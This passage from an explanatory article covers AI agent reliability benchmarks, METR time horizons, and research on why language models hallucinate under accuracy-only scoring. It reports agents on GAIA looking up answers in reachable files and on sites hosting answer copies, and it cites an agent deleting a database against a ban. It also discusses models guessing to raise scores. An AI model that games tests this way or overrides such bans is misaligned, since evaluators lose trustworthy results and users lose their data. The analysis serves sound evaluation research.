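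Only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists the faults in the other 24, which include wrong passenger details in the answer key and answers that require cancelling flights against the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. An agent that correctly solves a task with a faulty answer key is marked wrong, which also makes it look overconfident.

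GAIA had a different problem, which was that agents could find the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, describes three routes: the correct answer sat in a file the agent could open, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Looking up answers would tend to make an agent both accurate and consistent, so it could inflate either score. The researchers closed all three routes before producing the final results. They also fixed a fault in their own software that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

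The protocol called for running each task five times with the original wording to measure consistency. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could. Reasoning models don't allow turning it off, so they ran with their providers' default settings. In the other models, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests at once.

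To test prompt robustness, GPT-4o wrote five casual rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs included injected faults, such as timeouts, or changes to the environment, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

### Small gains on a compressed scale

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. In late November 2026, the dashboard still had no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, and no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The table gives results for four Google models and for GPT-5.5, which has its own Princeton University *Agent* page.

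| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | Airline accuracy | Airline reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

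Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare directly because reliability has less room to rise. Across both sets of tasks, the weakest of the 15 agents has an accuracy of 16.7% but a reliability of 0.69, and the best reliability is 0.87. Reliability would therefore look flat beside accuracy even if it were improving steadily. A fairer comparison is how much each newer model narrowed the gap to a perfect score. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the gap on GAIA shrank by 61% for accuracy and 38% for reliability. On the airline tasks, the reductions were 53% and 50%. For the Pro models, they were 50% and 18% on GAIA, and 37% and 26% on the airline tasks. By this measure, reliability improved less than accuracy in all four comparisons, though only slightly less for the Flash models on the airline tasks.

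Accuracy and overall reliability are also closely correlated. The correlation is 0.92 in the dashboard's combined scores for the 15 agents and 0.76 in the GAIA scores alone. Most of this comes from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with only 0.54 for consistency.

The link with predictability comes partly from the formula. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time. This measure, which makes up a third of the overall score, therefore depends on raw accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it.

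Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA, had a discrimination score of 0.57, little better than guessing, while the least accurate agent scored 0.73. On the airline tasks, discrimination rose in recent models, but from a low base. For most agents, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence still improved accuracy no more than discarding answers at random.

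Recent models broke fewer rules. Compliance across both sets of tasks ranged from 0.67 for the weakest agent to 0.99 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### What the outcome score measures

Outcome consistency is the probability that two runs of a task agree minus the probability that they disagree, which equals (2p − 1)² if the task's true chance of success is p. A score of 0.6 therefore means that two runs of a task agree 80% of the time.

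Five runs give too high an estimate of this quantity. A task can score only 1 (all runs agree), 0.36 (four against one) or 0.04 (three against two). An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but all five of its runs agree one time in 16 and exactly four agree five times in 16, so its average score is 0.2. With K runs, such an agent averages 1/K.

The size of this error depends on how many runs the scores are based on. The airline accuracies of 79.5% and 82.1% are possible if the dashboard counts three runs of each of the 26 tasks (62 and 64 successes out of 78), but not if it counts five. If it counts three, a coin-tossing agent would average 0.33 on those tasks.

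When runs are independent, the score can be corrected by multiplying it by K, the number of runs, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives GPT-5.5 an outcome consistency of 0.60. The corrected value is 0.50 with five runs and 0.40 with three, so two new attempts at the same GAIA question would both succeed or both fail only 70% to 75% of the time.

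The researchers have corrected this measure once. The formula in their February preprint used a type of variance meant for estimating a wider population from a sample, and as a result any task with both passes and failures scored zero. The published score was therefore the share of tasks whose runs all agreed, and *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75%. Four readers independently reported the mistake. The new formula divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have. The combined scores now run from 0.55 to 0.87, but part of that rise comes from giving partial credit to tasks with mixed results.

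The measure separates the two agents with 60% accuracy described earlier. The steady one scores 1. The erratic one has a true score of 0.04 and would average 0.23 when measured over five runs. But the difference shrinks in the overall score. Suppose the erratic agent uses the same actions and resources every time, is perfectly robust and reports 60% confidence. Its overall reliability would average 0.83, about the same as GPT-5.5's 0.84 across both sets of tasks, even though no agent with its accuracy could be more erratic.

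A more serious problem is that an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 79.2%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The researchers also found that some models are more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they fail them every time.

The formula can also give an agent a lower score after it improves. For an agent with accuracy a, true outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², by the same convexity argument that gives the minimum of pass^k. This minimum is 0.64 at 10% accuracy, zero at 50% and 0.64 at 90%. An agent that used to fail certain tasks almost every time and now solves them half the time may therefore become less consistent, even though it is more useful. Pass^k does not have this problem, because a higher chance of success on any task can only raise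 it.

Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But weak models also get high consistency scores by failing every time. And several of the small models ran with randomness turned off, while the reasoning models did not, so the comparison partly reflects their settings.

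Agents choose a similar mix of actions from run to run but perform them in a different order, which the researchers call a "what but not when" pattern. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page and answers in one run, then opens a page, searches and answers in the next. The mix is identical, so it scores 1, but two of the three steps are in different positions, so the order scores 0.33. Across the 15 agents, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order.

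Under these formulas, the order score can never be higher than the mix score, because any difference in the mix of actions produces at least as large a difference between the sequences. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it matters mainly to someone who has to audit or undo the agent's work.

Variation in resource use is easier to interpret. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA implies that cost and time typically vary by about half of their average when the model repeats a task. A company that pays for each call to a model would have to budget for this variation.

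### Faults, rewordings and broken rules

Most agents score close to 1 on fault robustness, and the researchers conclude that agents handle technical failures well but struggle with rewordings. But agents see few errors in these tests. The software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but retries each selected call up to three times before the agent sees an error. In the published code, the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time, and an error reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing any error. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a tool that stays broken for an hour.

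The environment changes were also mild. They included renamed fields, rearranged responses and different date formats, but not larger disruptions such as a new version of a tool. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests that generate such changes automatically.

Rewording had larger effects, particularly on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1. According to the researchers, this is because an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent on the open web may start a different search and drift further from the answer with each step.

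Some rewordings may change the meaning. In one published example, a customer's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which could include hand luggage. The example comes from a stronger style of rewording than the one used for the main results, but it shows how an agent can lose marks for reading an instruction correctly.

The robustness ratios compare total successes, so they can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 60 in the original wording and tasks 41 to 100 in the new one, its ratio is 1, although the result changed on 80 of the 100 tasks. Testers could detect this by counting the tasks whose result changes, provided they also ran the original wording twice to see how many results change by chance. The reliable@10 measure of Dong and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring success on every version of the same instruction.

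The harm scores rest on very little data. On GAIA, each of the 15 agents scores either 0.50 or 1.00, which suggests that the figures come from a handful of violations or none. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the conversion from its ratings is lenient. GPT-4o rates severity out of 10 and classes scores of 6 to 8 as high, a band that includes exposing personal data, but the final measure counts that band as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Only ratings above 8, for acts such as destroying data, get the full weight of 1.

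Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit, Operator and similar incidents before release. For Replit, they suggest checking the severity of errors and testing whether the agent still obeys the ban on deleting the database when the instructions are reworded. But they did not test these products, and small tests will usually miss rare disasters. If an agent destroys data once in 1,000 tasks, 130 runs have only a 12% chance of showing it even once. Testers would have a better chance if they wrote tasks that make the forbidden action more likely, but the failure rate they measured would not be the rate in ordinary use.

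### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They compare it to the observation that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, since no group can suffer more errors than another if there are none. They reply that current agents are far from perfect and will probably remain so, because researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

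The GAIA results give them some support, since an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both have an overall reliability of 0.82. But the part of the reply about harder tests applies to researchers more than to users. Applying a company's refund policy does not get harder each year, so a model's accuracy on that job could approach 100% while leading benchmarks remain unsolved. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy and pass^4 were already within 0.3 points of each other. Whether the objection holds depends on the job, and a company can check this for a narrow job by running its own cases repeatedly.

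Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that always follows the same route may be worse at getting around obstacles. During training, a model needs to try different approaches to find better ones. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and reply that users can change the weight of each measure or leave some out.

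That answer is sensible for a particular deployment, but it weakens the overall ranking. The action measures are irrelevant to a user who cares only whether the refund is correct, and leaving them out would raise GPT-5.5's position relative to agents that reach wrong answers through consistent actions. The reply also doesn't cover an agent that goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding, whose outcome score falls even though every user would welcome the change.

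The paper's reviewers had a different concern, about the word "reliability". Their comments led the researchers to consider a title that presented the work as measuring reliability rather than defining it. They kept the original title because other researchers were already citing it, but added a discussion of the engineering definition. In it, they say they disagree with advocates of formal definitions such as Zhao's mainly about whether to measure or formalize first, and note that software engineers also counted defects before building formal models.

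The study doesn't include reliability scores for people, either. People answer over 90% of GAIA questions correctly, which is better than these agents do on average, but that figure doesn't show whether a person who answers a question correctly today would do so again next week. It is therefore hard to say whether an outcome consistency of 0.84 is low compared with that of the staff an agent might replace.

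Rabanser and colleagues recommend that testers repeat tasks, vary the conditions and test again as tools and data change. They say developers should train for consistency and discrimination, the areas that have improved least. Organisations should use reliability results when deciding whether to deploy an agent, and should report and investigate incidents as airlines do. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. The study's data best support the first recommendation, because running each set of tasks only once would not have revealed the gap between GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA (0.61) and on the airline tasks (0.84).

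### Longer tasks

The Princeton tests are short, with limits of ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for an airline task. Agents increasingly do work that would take a person hours, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, which it calls the model's "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it predicts 80%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled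 about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of such results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time, and cannot recover from one. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

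P(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Solving P(t) = q for t gives the horizon for any success rate q as t = T × log₂(1/q). The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour could do 19-minute tasks with 80% success but only 52-second tasks with 99% success.

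Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, fairly close to the predicted third. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much further from the prediction. METR first estimated its horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to over twenty. Newer models have longer horizons, but these two estimates show how much a horizon can fall when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

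| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. The 99% figure in the last column comes from extending the curve through METR's two estimates, and it is about 1/37 of the figure from Ord's model. Neither figure is a measurement, because checking a 99% success rate takes hundreds of attempts at short tasks, and a single faulty task among them could decide the result.

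The fitted curve is flatter than the constant-rate curve, meaning that Opus 4.5 failed more often than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones. One possible reason is that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. If an agent cannot do 15% of tasks of every length and has a constant failure rate on the rest, its 80% horizon drops to 0.11 of its 50% horizon, and it has no 99% horizon. That would account for the extra failures on short tasks. The extra successes on long tasks need another explanation. The agent may notice and repair its mistakes, or some long tasks may be easy for a model because they consist of routine work that takes people a long time.

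## Guessing versus admitting ignorance on factual questions

Most of the tests described so far count each attempt as a success or a failure. On factual questions, a system can also admit that it does not know the answer. Accuracy scores count this admission the same as a wrong answer, although the admission is usually better for the user, who then knows to look elsewhere.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring is one reason language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. The article, published in *Nature*, is the final version of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

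### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns zero. The expected score for an answer is the probability that it is right, so any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

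One guess may add very little to a test score, but developers use these scores to choose their training data, methods and the versions they release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so a plausible invention could still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

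### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving t = L/(1 + L) for L gives

L = t/(1 − t),

so a tester who wants answers only when the chance of being right exceeds t should subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one. The table shows the expected score for answers with three different chances of being right.

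| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* article.)

Testers can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each question's score and dividing the result by 1 − t gives the version with negative marks. Neither idea is new. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers.

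### Two OpenAI models rescored

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular politician was vice president. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the preprint, gives results for two of the company's small models. The last three rows of the table show those results with the penalty rule applied.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
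|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −212 | −651 |

The older o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. It is therefore the better choice only for someone who would rather have an answer with a 4% chance of being right than no answer.

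However, both models score below zero at all three thresholds, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them with a score of zero. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, slightly too low to earn a positive score at t = 0.5.

Comparing two different models does not isolate the effect of abstaining, and nobody had told either model about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues reran both models and varied the instructions. With no instruction about scoring, GPT-5-mini (their name for gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When told that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong.

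Answering about 62 more questions in every 100 therefore produced six more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, the model was right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had been declining, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had been declining the questions it was less likely to get right. When told to guess, it also overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right. So o4-mini's lead on the ordinary test came from guessing more often rather than knowing more.

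### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues say a test has an open rubric if the question states how wrong answers and abstentions are scored. They tested four models on SimpleQA with and without such a statement, and with and without a simple check against hallucination. For the check, a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and otherwise replies "I don't know".

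Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The percentages come from the runs with no stated rule. The wrong-answer rates are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
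| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it improved all four scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so it raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

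Stating the rule helped even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With few exceptions, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Accuracy also rose when the instructions said there was no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the questions when the instructions did not mention scoring, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. GPT-5, which had rarely abstained, rose only from 49% to 50%. The gap between the two models shrank from 12 points to four, so most of the original gap came from how often each model guessed.

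Kalai and colleagues conclude that under an open rubric the check helps at every penalty, including zero, so developers would have a consistent reason to adopt it. But at zero penalty they tested a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. The resulting gains of one or two points show that choosing between two attempts beats making one, but they don't measure the effect of abstaining.

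### Facts that appear once in the training data

The argument about scoring explains why guessing might persist in finished models. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of guessing to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a person's birthday that it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

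To estimate how often this happens, they use a method due to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has not seen. A model that imitates the source will produce such statements about as often, but it will have to make up the dates, and almost all of them will be wrong.

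The theorem makes this precise. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In this formula, s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model and its training data. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion training statements, close to the simple estimate, but only 7.7% with a million, because the third term is still large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate is close to s, so the bound could not be much higher.

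The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods and that later questions have the same mix as the training questions. It also assumes each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is picked at random, independently of the others. Relaxing some of these assumptions would lead to more errors, since a model can also copy false statements. But the independence assumption makes the problem harder than it often is, because a model can sometimes infer a fact it has not seen, such as a person's likely native language from their birthplace.

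The most important assumption concerns δ, which is small if the statements the model rates as likely have the same total probability in its output as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probability of text, not the confidence a model reports to a user. Pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ, so the theorem does not rule out a model that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining.

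The theorem fits only some of models' errors. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear repeatedly in the training data. But they have often invented references to books and papers, even though most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store a list of titles than a database.

### Accuracy and wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

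The *Nature* experiments used models from 2025. For newer models, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that reports right and wrong answers separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the first version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page.

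Besides accuracy, the benchmark has two main measures. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions and partial answers.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows that a model can be highly accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. Its accuracy was 57%, the highest of any model so far, according to the website Live in the Future. Its hallucination rate was 86%, according to *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the blog arrowtsx.dev that relays the benchmark's results. These figures imply that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained or answered partially on only 6%. Its net score was therefore about 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had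 scored 33.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised and harder set of questions, put Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026 on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). It was wrong on about 12% of questions, a third of GPT-5.5's rate on the older set. This contradicts Live in the Future's conclusion that the models with the highest scores are the most likely to bluff. A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at, which supports the view that much of reliability follows from accuracy.

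Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, but it did not abstain very often when it lacked the answer. It answered about 57% of the remaining questions wrongly, and this share is its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on the December page, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, a 4.2% rate means Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions. In November 2025, by contrast, Llama 3.1 405B's rate of 51% was among the lowest of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

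Which of the two leaders ranks higher depends on the penalty for a mistake. Claude Fable 5.2 comes first when the penalty is 1 point. With a penalty of 9 points, its answers would score about −29 per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon's would score at least 24. This result applies only to the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave, and it might abstain more if the question stated the 9-point penalty.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 questions in 100 right, gets six wrong and declines four has a rate of 60%. One that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40 has a lower rate, 50%, although it gives nearly seven times as many wrong answers.

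The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it, its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions not answered correctly, down from 21, and its rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This affects the company's headline ranking, in which accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and "non-hallucination" for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If non-hallucination means one minus the hallucination rate, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points to the model's ranking score through accuracy but subtract 0.14 through non-hallucination. The net score, by contrast, always rises when a right answer replaces an abstention.

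The benchmark also covers only questions with short, checkable answers, and the company keeps most of its current questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so the secrecy seems to have made little difference to the results so far, and there is no sign that developers have trained their models on the public questions.

### Too much caution

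A model can also abstain too often. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate on the December page, at 8%, behind two Google models. A model that small can store relatively few facts, but a low rate doesn't require many, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. OpenAI notes that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

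The penalty rule discourages declining too often better than the hallucination rate does. Declining everything earns zero, and declining a question with an 80% chance of success gives up an expected 0.6 points at t = 0.5. Whether a model is too cautious still depends on the user. A historian who can check a date in seconds may prefer a model that always offers its best guess, and ordinary accuracy is close to the right measure for that user.

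### Choosing the penalty

The penalty that suits one use may be wrong for another. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching penalties to real harm is impractical in a general benchmark, but reply that testers can state the penalty in the question and try several. A model that judges its own chances well can then do well at every penalty by changing which questions it answers. If the question doesn't state the penalty, the model has to use one level of caution, which will be wrong for some uses.

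A company can calculate the threshold for its particular use. If a right answer saves an employee five minutes and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to fix, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 times the reward for a right one, and the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to stating the rule. Users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so an open-rubric test does not show what a model does in ordinary conversation. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of questions with no instruction about scoring and 1.5% when told to guess, so a company would have to test the model with its own instructions. The rule also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it cannot be used to score a reply such as "probably 1912, but check".

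### Errors that the incentive does not explain

Some confident errors have little to do with guessing for points. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard without step-by-step reasoning. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data and make mistakes on questions unlike any they have seen. A penalty for wrong answers, however large, will not stop a model from giving a wrong answer when it is certain of it.

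The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest this matters. The four models had been told that unlikely answers would lose them points, and they still answered too many questions. A defender of the incentive account can reasonably reply that developers had trained these models under the old scoring, and that a sentence in the question could hardly undo that. But then the experiment does not test whether accuracy-based scoring causes hallucination. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for accuracy alone and penalising the other for wrong answers. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the problem the incentive explains.

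Kalai and colleagues also argue that separate hallucination tests are not enough and that the main benchmarks have to change. Gemini 4 Carbon's results are some evidence against this. Google reduced the model's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience to a very low level while the benchmark company's headline index still weighted accuracy twice as heavily as non-hallucination. The results could also mean that published hallucination rates, even with a small weight, have begun to influence what developers build.

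## Answers with a stated confidence

A penalty for wrong answers makes a system more careful, but someone has to decide in advance how careful it should be. If the system instead attaches a probability to every answer, each user can decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person, depending on how serious an error would be. This is the strongest argument for the view that accuracy, calibration and abstention together cover most of what matters.

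### Choosing which answers to accept

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error.

Suppose that checking an answer by hand takes H minutes and always gives the right result, while an error that slips through takes E minutes to fix. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right costs (1 − p)E minutes on average. The user should accept it when that is less than H, which means when

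p > 1 − H/E.

If a check takes 3 minutes, the threshold is 0.5 for a user who needs 6 minutes to fix an error, 0.75 for one who needs 12, and 0.85 for one who needs 20.

The table applies this to 20 answers from an imaginary system, five at each of four confidence levels. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The last three columns give the total minutes spent on checks and errors.

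| Lowest confidence accepted | Right at this level | Coverage | Risk | E = 6 | E = 12 | E = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 of 5 | 25% | 0% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 50% | 10% | 36 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 75% | 20% | 33 | 51 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 30% | 36 | 72 | 120 |

Checking all 20 answers would take 60 minutes. The user who loses the most from an error does best by accepting only the five answers with the highest stated confidence. The middle user does best by accepting ten, and the user who loses the least by accepting 15. All three save time with the same system, even though 30% of its answers are wrong.

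A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Its average height, about 15% here, is the area under the curve (AURC), and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the general version, which adds answers one at a time, from most to least confident. If this system's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the risk would be about 30% at every level of coverage.

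The user whose errors take 6 minutes would still do slightly worse by trusting the stated confidence levels. All four are above that user's threshold of 0.5, so the user would accept every answer and spend 36 minutes instead of 33. This happens because the system reports 60% confidence in answers that are right only 40% of the time.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures gaps of this kind. Testers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

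ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

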